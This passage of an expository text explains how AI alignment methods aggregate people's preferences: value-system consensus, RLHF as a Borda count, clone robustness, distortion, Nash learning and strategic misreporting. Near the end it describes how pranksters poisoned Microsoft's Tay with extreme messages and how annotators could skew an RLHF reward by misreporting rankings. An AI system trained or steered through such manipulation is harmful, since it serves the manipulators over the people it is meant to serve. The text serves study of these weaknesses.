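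### Several agreements instead of one

Merging may also produce a meaning that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues mention people who associate security with gun control and others who associate it with owning a gun. Averaging the two produces a meaning that matches neither view. We could instead list "public security" and "personal security" as separate values, or group people with similar views and look for a consensus within each group.

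Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues take the second approach. In their method, each person has an agent that starts with that person's judgements and weights. The agent also has two confidence bounds, which say how far an agreement may differ from the person's own judgements and weights. The agents then form groups without a central coordinator:

1. Two agents form a link if their judgements and their weights are both close enough for the stricter of the two.
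2. In each round, every agent moves its numbers slightly towards those of its neighbours, and slightly back towards what its owner originally thought.
3. If two linked agents are now too far apart, the link breaks. Agents that have come close enough can form new links.

The pull towards the original numbers weakens over time, so each group of agents that stay connected ends up with its own shared value system.

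An agreement is a weighted average of the members' original judgements, in which people count for more on the values they care about. The four friends introduced at the start score the safety of a private car 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average of their scores is 3.5, but a single agreement among all four would give 3.1, because the second friend counts four times as much as the first on this value.

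Whether the friends would all join one agreement depends on their bounds. The table shows how far apart the friends are, measured as the straight-line distance between their full sets of numbers.

| Friends | Distance between judgements | Distance between weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and second | 8.1 | 0.49 |
| First and third | 11.9 | 0.24 |
| First and fourth | 14.7 | 0.24 |
| Second and third | 6.6 | 0.42 |
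| Second and fourth | 8.1 | 0.24 |
| Third and fourth | 4.7 | 0.24 |

Suppose everyone accepts a distance of up to 5 for judgements and 0.3 for weights. Only the third and fourth friends form a link, so there are three agreements, two of which have a single member. The third friend had found both options equally safe, but in the new agreement car sharing scores 5.3 for safety and the private car 1.8. If the limits were 7 and 0.45, the second friend could also join through a link with the third, but the first would still be alone with the private car.

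Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present the bounds as a way to minimize decision divergence. This is too optimistic, because even a small change in someone's value system can reverse a close decision, though a large change may leave a clear decision unaffected. The published rule also compares the agents' current positions, not their original ones, so a long series of small compromises could move someone further from their original views than their bound allows. An agent could prevent this by checking the distance to its owner's original views before accepting the agreement.

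Another supposed advantage is privacy, because agents exchange data only with their neighbours and no central server stores everything. But linked agents still have to reveal their owners' values to each other, and in the experiments every agent could contact all the others.

### Results for the Dutch and European data

The researchers tested the method on the two cases that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used. The energy data now covered 876 residents, none of whom had said how far they were willing to compromise, so the researchers gave everyone the same bounds. They set these at the first, second and third quartiles of the distances between pairs of people, and then at the largest distance.

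| Bounds | Energy policy: groups | European values: groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Second quartile (the median) | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

For energy policy, they consider eight groups the best compromise. With 45 groups, there was one large group and many people on their own. With eight, the average distance between the judgements of two members of the same group was 0.84, compared with 2.47 when everyone was in one group. The eight groups wanted very different things. One group's first choice was for the municipality to become a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, which another group ranked last.

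In the European data, the median bounds produced two groups. One consisted mainly of Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and gave religiosity more weight. The other consisted mainly of Western European countries and leaned towards permissiveness. The paper says that the more religious group judged divorce and same-sex parents more favourably, but the labels are probably swapped, since the data for individual countries show the opposite. With the labels corrected, religious people's view of same-sex parents is −0.62 in the mainly Eastern group and 0.11 in the mainly Western one, so the single consensus of −0.22 for p = 2 describes neither group well.

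Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that individual utilities were substantially higher than with the earlier method. In the energy case, the "utilitarian" consensus left some people with very low utilities. The "egalitarian" consensus kept everyone's utility for the merged judgements between −12.3 and −8, but most people did better in the new groups. In the European case, even two groups narrowed the range considerably.

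These gains are less impressive than they sound. "Utility" here is minus the squared distance between a person's value system and the agreement, adjusted for the values that person cares about. The new method directly maximises this utility within each group, while the earlier one minimises other distances. Smaller groups also make a close fit easier, and if everyone had their own agreement, all utilities would reach the maximum of zero. The results do show that one consensus fits these populations badly, but not that anyone would be happier with the resulting policies.

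### When the groups must share one decision

Separate agreements are most useful when people can make separate decisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if members of the same group tend to live near each other. But some decisions apply to everyone, and dividing people into the eight groups doesn't make these much easier, because each of the six energy policies was the favourite of at least one group, sometimes in a tie.

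Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to find a consensus for each community and then merge these into one. The result depends on how much each community counts. Suppose the first four people in the congestion charge example form one group, with an average of 0.575, and the fifth person is alone with −0.9. If the groups count in proportion to their size, the average is 0.28, the same as without groups. If they count equally, it is −0.16, because one person has as much influence as the other four together. Whoever sets the bounds then has a lot of power over the outcome, because the bounds determine the groups. The groups could vote instead, but Arrow's theorem applies to groups as well as individuals.

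People could also discuss their values before merging them. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that discussion can bring people closer to a common understanding of a value, which would make the merger more meaningful. It can also lead to groupthink or push people further apart, and large numbers of people are unlikely to take part. The agreements could help, because eight representatives can hold a discussion that 876 residents can't. The representatives would also know whether they disagree about what a value means or how much it matters.

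If a decision comes up often, the groups can take turns. Three of the four friends prefer car sharing overall, so the group could use car sharing on three trips out of four and take the private car on the fourth. A municipality can't take turns over a wind farm, because it will stand for decades.

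## How training on human feedback combines preferences

Companies that train chatbots usually fit one reward model to many annotators' choices, rather than writing down people's value systems and merging them. Fitting the model implicitly combines the annotators' preferences by a rule close to the Borda count, an old voting method.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company first fits a reward model r to the annotators' choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability

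σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An annotator is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores. The chance of choosing the higher-scored response is 73% if it leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. The company looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

The company then trains the language model on these scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of a response is proportional to

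old probability × e^(k × r(y)),

where a weaker penalty means a larger k.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so A beats both alternatives by majority vote. But with unlimited comparisons, B has the highest best-fitting score, at 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

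If the original model produced the three responses equally often, training with k = 1 would give B a probability of 51%, A 38% and C 11%. With k = 10, B would get more than 95%. Strong optimisation can therefore make the model give one response almost every time, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others.

### The reward follows the Borda count

B comes first because it has the highest Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to another one drawn at random. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its score is 0.7. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6, and C scores 0.2.

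*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward always ranks responses in this order if there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

Raising a response's score makes its recorded wins more probable and its recorded losses less probable. The scores fit best when these two effects cancel out, which happens exactly when the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. In the example, the scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 70%, which is B's actual win rate.

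Let f(t) be the average predicted win rate of a response with reward t against all the responses, including itself, which counts as half a win. A higher reward raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, so f increases with t. At the best fit, f of a response's reward equals its Borda score (with the half win included, which doesn't change the order here). So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

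B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. B's dependence on C is harder to defend. If the annotators had never seen C, which they all rank below B, A would have won by 60% to 40%. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

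The result also depends on how the company prepares its data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the annotators' individual answers with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. The reward then follows a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, this step would change the winner to A, even though it looks like it only removes noise from the data.

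### Near-copies of a response

A language model often gives the same answer in several wordings. Suppose we add a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below A. A now beats its copy every time and the other two responses 60% of the time, so its Borda score rises to 0.73. B now loses to both A and the copy 60% of the time, so its score falls to 0.6. A overtakes B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

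Copies made the Chinese restaurant lose in the earlier example, but under the Borda count they can help the original option win, even when they are no worse than it. If annotators can't tell A from its copies and choose between them at random, three copies are enough to put A ahead of B.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that ordinary reward learning has this weakness and proposes a fix. Each response is treated as a point in a space of possible responses, and its weight is the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of its two responses.

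An example from Procaccia and colleagues places responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and weights them 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight of the response at (1, 1) to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights change little. The researchers prove that when responses are weighted this way, adding a close enough copy hardly changes the rewards.

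The theorem assumes that each person's reward changes smoothly, so that people pick a response over a very close copy about half the time. Our first copy breaks this assumption because everyone ranks it below A, as they might if it contained a typo. If A and this copy each get half of A's original weight, A's weighted score is 0.65 and B's is 0.63, so A still overtakes B.

The repair also needs a measure of similarity, which in practice means an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may have similar embeddings, and the method would then treat opposite answers as near-copies. Someone also has to decide which region of the embedding space counts as possible responses, since this affects the weights.

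Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used the language model gpt-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance with the original data, but to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method's averages stayed roughly the same. This confirms that the effect can persist in a neural network trained on real text. But the annotators were simulated, and the researchers say they don't know how common such copies are in practice.

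### Rewards that contradict every annotator

A reward model that sets each response's score independently never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Real reward models can't set scores independently, because they have to score responses that no annotator has seen. They calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that fitting such a reward can overrule a unanimous preference, which no standard voting method does. The example below is a smaller version of theirs, with two features and four responses.

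| Response | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of the annotators rank the responses W, X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them Y, Z, X, W. Everyone prefers Y to Z. Each ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 3 for the majority and −1 and 0 for the minority, so the model can represent any one annotator's ranking.

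The best-fitting weights are roughly 0.6 and 0.3. Z then scores 0 and Y scores −0.01 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 0.3 = −0.0045, so the reward ranks Z above Y. Most of the data concern large differences, such as the one between W and Z, which raise the first weight. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

Ge and colleagues prove the result for a wide class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. One number in the published proof is wrong but can be corrected. More flexible rewards don't necessarily prevent the failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that it also occurs when rewards are polynomials of limited degree. They find that unanimity holds if the compared responses differ evenly in all directions, but a company would have to arrange its data to meet this condition.

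Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that avoids the problem. It fills the collective ranking from the top. At each place, it considers only the responses that some weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. This requires at least one weighted sum to be consistent with all the unanimous preferences, which is guaranteed if every annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum.

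Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often a linear reward reverses the preferences of real people. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each case, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers represented each statement by 768 numbers and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 questions at a time. The reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous.

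The first figure is better evidence for Ge and colleagues' result, because a perfect fit with free scores would have reversed none of the unanimous preferences. The second is partly due to the Borda count, which overrules some majorities anyway. Nasipuri and colleagues' own method, which directly penalises reversals, reduced the two figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. But they counted reversals in the same preferences they had fitted, so we don't know which reward would do better on new statements. Companies often train the features along with the weights, which could make the problem smaller or larger.

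### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else, but for poorer students the information could decide whether they can afford college. The chatbot learns from the majority's answers to leave out the grant.

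Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1, and 19% of students get a utility of 1 from a response about the grant and 0 from one about campus life. The other 81% get 0.1 from the response about campus life and 0 from the one about the grant. Each student answers one question and sometimes makes mistakes, following the Bradley–Terry model. A student with the largest possible difference in utility chooses the response that is worse for them 1% of the time. A student who slightly prefers the response about campus life chooses the one about the grant 39% of the time.

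Each response wins half the comparisons. The average utility is 0.19 for the grant and 0.08 for campus life. Suppose the preferences are reversed in a second population, so that 19% care a lot about campus life and 81% slightly prefer the grant. The comparisons are again split evenly, but campus life is now the better response. No method can use this data to tell the two populations apart, however many students answer.

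Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. But the learned reward does put the responses in the right order if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response and this pattern isn't too unusual. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about campus life.

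The researchers tested their theory in a simulation where options have values from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option equals its value. From 0.8 up, the utility is either twice the value or zero, with equal probability. The average utility therefore keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda score drops at 0.8, from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned reward followed the Borda score.

A test on language models used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both sets of choices has no information about which criterion an annotator used. The researchers gave the reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often the harmful response got the higher score.

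| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the failures on jailbreak prompts to 13.4% in the best case, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. This caution suits a choice between helpful and harmful responses, but it would not suit the grant, because a response that helps some students enormously and bores the rest also has a wide range.

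### How much can be lost

Even if a method can't always find the best response, it might never do much worse. Distortion measures this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted the idea from voting theory. Let U(x) be the average utility of response x across the population, and U(f) the average utility of what method f produces with unlimited comparisons. The distortion of f is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

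max U(x) / U(f).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers response x to response y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). β measures how reliable people's answers are, and is the same for everyone. The two responses in a comparison are independent random draws from the same distribution. They analyse one prompt at a time, so they leave out errors in generalising to new prompts.

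They prove that if each person answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when there are many possible responses. This is close to β/2 unless β is small. In the student example β is about 4.6, which gives 2.34. The proof uses a population like those students, but with many responses, each of which wins half its comparisons. One of them is much better on average than the rest, and no method can do better than guess which.

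The bound gets worse as people's answers become more reliable because mistakes carry information. If people make more mistakes when they hardly care, how often they make them is evidence of how much they care. Someone who never makes mistakes gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot.

Reward learning does worse than this bound. If the penalty for moving away from the original model is negligible, the distortion of reward learning is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound above, so at most 5.5 for β = 4.6. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

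If the trained model has to stay close to the original, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with β. Suppose that 5% of people get a utility of 1 from response E and 0 from D and F, while the others get 1 from F, 0.22 from D and 0 from E. In the comparisons, F makes up 98% of the responses, and D and E make up 1% each. E beats F 5.9% of the time, because the 5% strongly prefer it, while D beats F 5.0% of the time. Since almost all comparisons are with F, E gets a higher reward than D. But about 70% of people would choose D over E, and D's average utility is four times as high.

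This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give response F. But if the original model almost never gives F, and the penalty keeps the new model close to the original, only D and E are effectively available, and the new model learns to give E. This can happen only if most of the comparisons involve responses that the original model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward learning can do when the responses in the comparisons come from the original model.

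The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit, so the top model may not have the highest average utility for users. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one model in a pair can depend on the other, the distortion can be unbounded.

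### Choosing by lottery

The alternative with the best possible distortion is based on a voting method called maximal lotteries, rather than on a reward. It picks a response at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, 30% rank them B > C > A, and 30% rank them C > A > B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, so every response would lose to another in a majority vote. A reward model would give the highest reward to A, which has the highest Borda score.

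Annotators' preferences can be used to define a game in which two players each choose a response. A player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the other one. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. The table shows the payoffs for the player who chooses the row.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
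| **B** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

A player who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices. The safe strategy is to choose at random so that no reply gives the opponent an advantage. If the probabilities of A, B and C are a, b and c, the average payoff against each reply has to be zero:

- against A: −0.4b + 0.2c = 0, so c = 2b
- against B: 0.4a − 0.4c = 0, so a = c
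- against C: −0.2a + 0.4b = 0, which follows from the other two.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. For any alternative, on average at least as many annotators will prefer the lottery's response as will prefer the alternative.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this to language models. Developers use a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, instead of a reward model. The chatbot then trains against versions of itself until, ideally, no other policy produces responses that people prefer to the chatbot's more than half the time. Here too, training usually penalizes moving away from the original model.

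Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee. This holds however the comparisons are sampled and however close the chatbot must stay to the original model. When the chatbot must stay close, its distortion is measured against the best policy under the same limit.

The proof relies on the fact that the curve σ is not too far from a straight line. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

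σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility (the best policy). Therefore, if u is the utility of the Nash policy's response and v is the utility of the best policy's response, the left side averaged over people and responses is at least zero. So the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy, a factor that equals the lower bound.

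A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in some cases. In the example at the start of this section, A wins every majority contest, so the lottery always chooses A, and 40% of people always get the response they like least. Suppose the majority gives A a utility of 1, B 0.9 and C 0, while the minority gives B 1, C 0.9 and A 0. The average utility is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A, so reward learning does better by choosing B. This assumes, as the example did, that annotators never make mistakes. With β = 4.6, annotators in the majority would often choose B over A by mistake because they prefer A only slightly. B would then win 63% of its comparisons with A, and the lottery would switch to B.

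Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery's result for the other responses. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

### What a second comparison adds

So far, each person has answered only one question. Suppose half the users of a chatbot love jokes and half hate them. If each user compares one joking response with one serious response, the result is a tie, just as it would be if no one cared either way. Two such comparisons per user are enough to distinguish these cases, because almost everyone who chooses the joke once chooses it again in the divided population, compared with only half in the indifferent one.

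Halpern and colleagues report two 2026 studies of this idea. Both assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. One comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response a more egalitarian rule should prefer. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people are of each type. A developer could then choose any social welfare function, such as the Nash welfare or the sum of utilities, and train for it.

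The features matter here because they let the algorithm combine answers about different responses. Asking each student about the same two responses twice would not distinguish the two populations. If each answer were independent, 31% of each population would choose the grant both times. With three questions, 23% of the first population would choose the grant every time, compared with 19% of the second. But real people would probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so repeating the question is not a practical way to measure how much they care.

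Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't help if the training ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses every majority contest. This includes reward learning and Nash learning, which use only the overall win rates. To benefit from the extra comparisons, a company would have to record which ones came from the same annotator and use a method that uses patterns in them. It could also ask annotators to pick the best of three responses, or measure how long they take to decide, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference.

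## When people misreport their preferences

The methods described so far mostly treat people's reports and behaviour as honest. But someone who knows how an AI system combines preferences can often get a better result for themselves by misrepresenting their own.

This problem doesn't arise when a system serves one person. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized Russell's proposal for a machine that is uncertain about human preferences. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. The human may behave unusually to teach the robot, for example by doing a little of two favourite tasks instead of a lot of one. But both gain when the robot guesses right,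 so the human has no reason to mislead it.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several humans. The robot maximises a social welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's rewards, while each human cares only about their own.

Suppose Jonas and Kira share a robot that has one free hour. It asks each of them to rate two tasks from 0 to 10 and does the task with the higher total.

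| | Cook dinner | Tidy the flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jonas | 6 | 4 |
| Kira | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | 8 | **13** |
| Sum if Jonas claims 10 and 0 | **12** | 9 |

If both are honest, the robot tidies the flat. If Jonas exaggerates, it cooks, which is better for Jonas (6 instead of 4) but much worse for Kira (2 instead of 9). Kira can respond by claiming 0 for cooking and 10 for tidying. Both tasks then total 10, and the reported scores no longer show that Kira cares more about the choice than Jonas does.

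### Gibbard's theorems

A procedure is incentive-compatible, or "strategyproof", if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The robot could achieve this by tossing a coin to decide whose favourite task to do. Exaggerating would then be pointless, but the average total would be 10.5 instead of 13.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) considered procedures that leave nothing to chance, have at least three possible outcomes, and allow people to have any preferences. He showed that if everyone in such a procedure always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person is a dictator.

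In plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, and when there are three options, a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose you value options A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the two other voters choose B and C. If you vote for A, there is a three-way tie, and a random tiebreak is worth 0.33 to you on average. If you vote for B, it wins, and you get 0.4. But if the others had chosen A and C, voting for A would have been better, so your best vote depends on theirs.

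Adding chance to a voting procedure helps only a little. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) proved that every incentive-compatible way of turning rankings into a lottery is a random mixture of unilateral rules, in which only one person can affect the outcome, and duple rules, in which only two outcomes are possible. If the procedure must also never choose an option when everyone prefers another, the only ones left are random dictatorships, which draw one person by lottery and choose that person's favorite option. Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) covers the more general case where people choose from any finite list of strategies, not just rankings.

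This generality matters for AI because a robot may learn from what people do without asking them to vote. Fickinger and colleagues treat a demonstration as a kind of ballot and the robot's subsequent behavior as the outcome of the vote. If people care little about the demonstration itself, Gibbard's theorems apply. The robot must then obey one person or limit itself to two possible trajectories, unless it chooses partly at random. If it does, it can only mix unilateral and duple rules, leaving aside strategies that are best only for very special preferences.

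### Misleading a robot by example

A common form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the robot would visit each kind of place as often as people did on average. Suppose Kira wants the robot to water the garden 10 times a week, and Jonas never waters it. If Kira demonstrates 10 waterings, the average is only 5, so Kira can get the desired 10 by demonstrating 20.

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such misleading demonstrations and tested it on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two simulated people each demonstrated a 40-step route, and the robot inferred a single reward from both. The second person valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second person did best by demonstrating the route they preferred. When the first person valued only the third feature, the program found a route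 that served the second person better than the honest one, because it led the robot to infer a different reward.

In a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find these demonstrations quickly, so the calculation isn't hard enough to protect against misreporting. However, the program had exact information about the other person's demonstration and the robot's learning method. People rarely know this much, but they can exaggerate their preferences with much less knowledge.

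The second paper gives the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from messages on Twitter. Within 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. They knew that a machine was learning from them, and sending the messages took almost no effort.

### Demonstrations that cost something

If Kira has to water the garden 20 times to mislead the robot, the extra work may not be worth it. Fickinger and colleagues use this extra work to encourage people to be honest.

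Their first paper models the situation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses which of several slot machine arms to pull. Here each arm is an action. The robot can choose an action itself or let one of the humans operate it. The humans know how much each action is worth to them, and each person's values add up to 1. The robot sees which action a person chooses but not how much they value it.

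Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the robot needs. Suppose two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but each person demonstrates their own favorite instead. A robot that only copies what it has seen will get a total of 0.6, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. If it served only one person, a single perfect demonstration would be enough to show it the best action.

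To deal with dishonest demonstrations, suppose each person operates the robot T times, and the robot then acts once by itself. Let R be the value of a person's favourite action, Δ the gap between it and their next best, and γ a share between 0 and 1. If

T > R / ((1 − γ)Δ),

then any strategy that chooses a favourite action less than a share γ of the time is worse than an honest one. Someone who follows such a strategy makes more than (1 − γ)T dishonest choices, and each costs at least Δ. The robot's single action can't be worth more than R, so it can't make up for the loss. For someone who values the actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, more than 30 demonstrations rule out being honest less than 90% of the time.

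The robot can manage with fewer demonstrations if it treats them as votes. It counts the action each person demonstrated most often as that person's vote, then takes the action with the most votes. To change their vote, a person must be dishonest at least half the time, so seven demonstrations are enough for the person in this example. This procedure is incentive-compatible even though it has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes. It doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorems, because they apply only when people care solely about the result, and here people also care about the demonstrations.

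These numbers depend on the robot acting only once. If it acted 100 times, the possible gain from lying would be 100 times as large, and people would need about 100 times as many demonstrations. The argument also assumes that nobody changes their own demonstrations to reward or punish someone else's.

Even a single demonstration reduces the incentive to lie. In the vote with three people and three options, suppose your values for the options add up to 1 and the others split their votes between your second and third choices. You then gain by voting for your second choice instead of your favourite if you value your second choice at more than 1/3, which is true for one third of all possible sets of values. If you also have to carry out the action you vote for, and this matters as much to you as the robot's action, you lose the difference in value between your first and second choices by lying.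 With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, you would gain 0.07 and lose 0.1, so you would stay honest. With 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, you would gain 0.14 and lose only 0.01. The share of values for which lying can benefit you falls to 1/9.

The second paper reports these two figures. The first paper gives the share that becomes safe as 1/9, but it should be 2/9, the difference between the two figures.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a way to learn people's full rankings. In each round, everyone names an action, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't named it before. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an action at random, so people have a reason to name their favourites early. An action gets 1 point from a person who names it first, 1/2 from one who names it second, 1/3 from one who names it third, and so on. If the robot gets through all the rounds,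 it picks an action with probability proportional to the action's points.

With M actions, the method's distortion, or worst-case welfare ratio, grows no faster than √(M log M). A random choice has a distortion of M, so the improvement is large when there are many actions. With few actions, the method can do worse than a random choice. For the two people with values of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), it chooses the compromise only about 30% of the time, while a random choice would pick it a third of the time.

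The final lottery is also less of an exception to Gibbard's result than it may seem, because it is equivalent to a mixture of unilateral rules, which the theorems allow. The robot would get the same probabilities by drawing one person at random and then taking that person's first, second or third choice with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3.

### How much people must earn themselves

The second paper calls a procedure "collegial" if people obtain enough of the reward through their own work. Each person maximises

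β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behaviour),

where β is the importance of their own work. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, the paper's result is that β > M is enough to make honesty the best strategy under any learning method. A dishonest demonstration costs at least β × 1, and the robot can't provide more than M in return. If rewards can be fractions, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best action and a worse one.

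This condition is very demanding. With rewards from 0 to 10, β must exceed 10. If the robot does someone's favourite action, that person still gets more than 10/11 (91%) of their total reward from their own work. The published threshold also seems to cover only single-step tasks. In a ten-step task, a small lie could still reduce the reward from a person's own work by only 1 × β, while the robot's behaviour could be worth up to 10 × M. The threshold would then be 100, and people would have to get over 99% of their total reward from their own work.

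In the grid experiment, the second person had a reason to be honest only when β was above about 100. Honesty clearly increased the total welfare from the robot's route. But if that route is worth about as much to a person as their own demonstration, the robot adds only about 1% to what the person has already earned.

A lower β can still reduce lying, as the vote with three people shows. The approach suits a robot that learns from people doing their normal jobs and then helps them a little. It suits a widely used chatbot much less, because an annotator spends a few seconds on each comparison and the resulting model may answer millions of people.

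Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. This would probably have stopped the pranksters. But fear of consequences can also make people hide honest opinions, so the more careful demonstrations it produces aren't always more truthful.

### Annotators who want to steer a chatbot

Annotators can manipulate the usual way of training a chatbot on human feedback because the reward follows the Borda count. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest reward. A's supporters can pretend to like B least just by choosing C over B whenever they see that pair. If a third of them do this, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, level with A's. If slightly more do, A wins.

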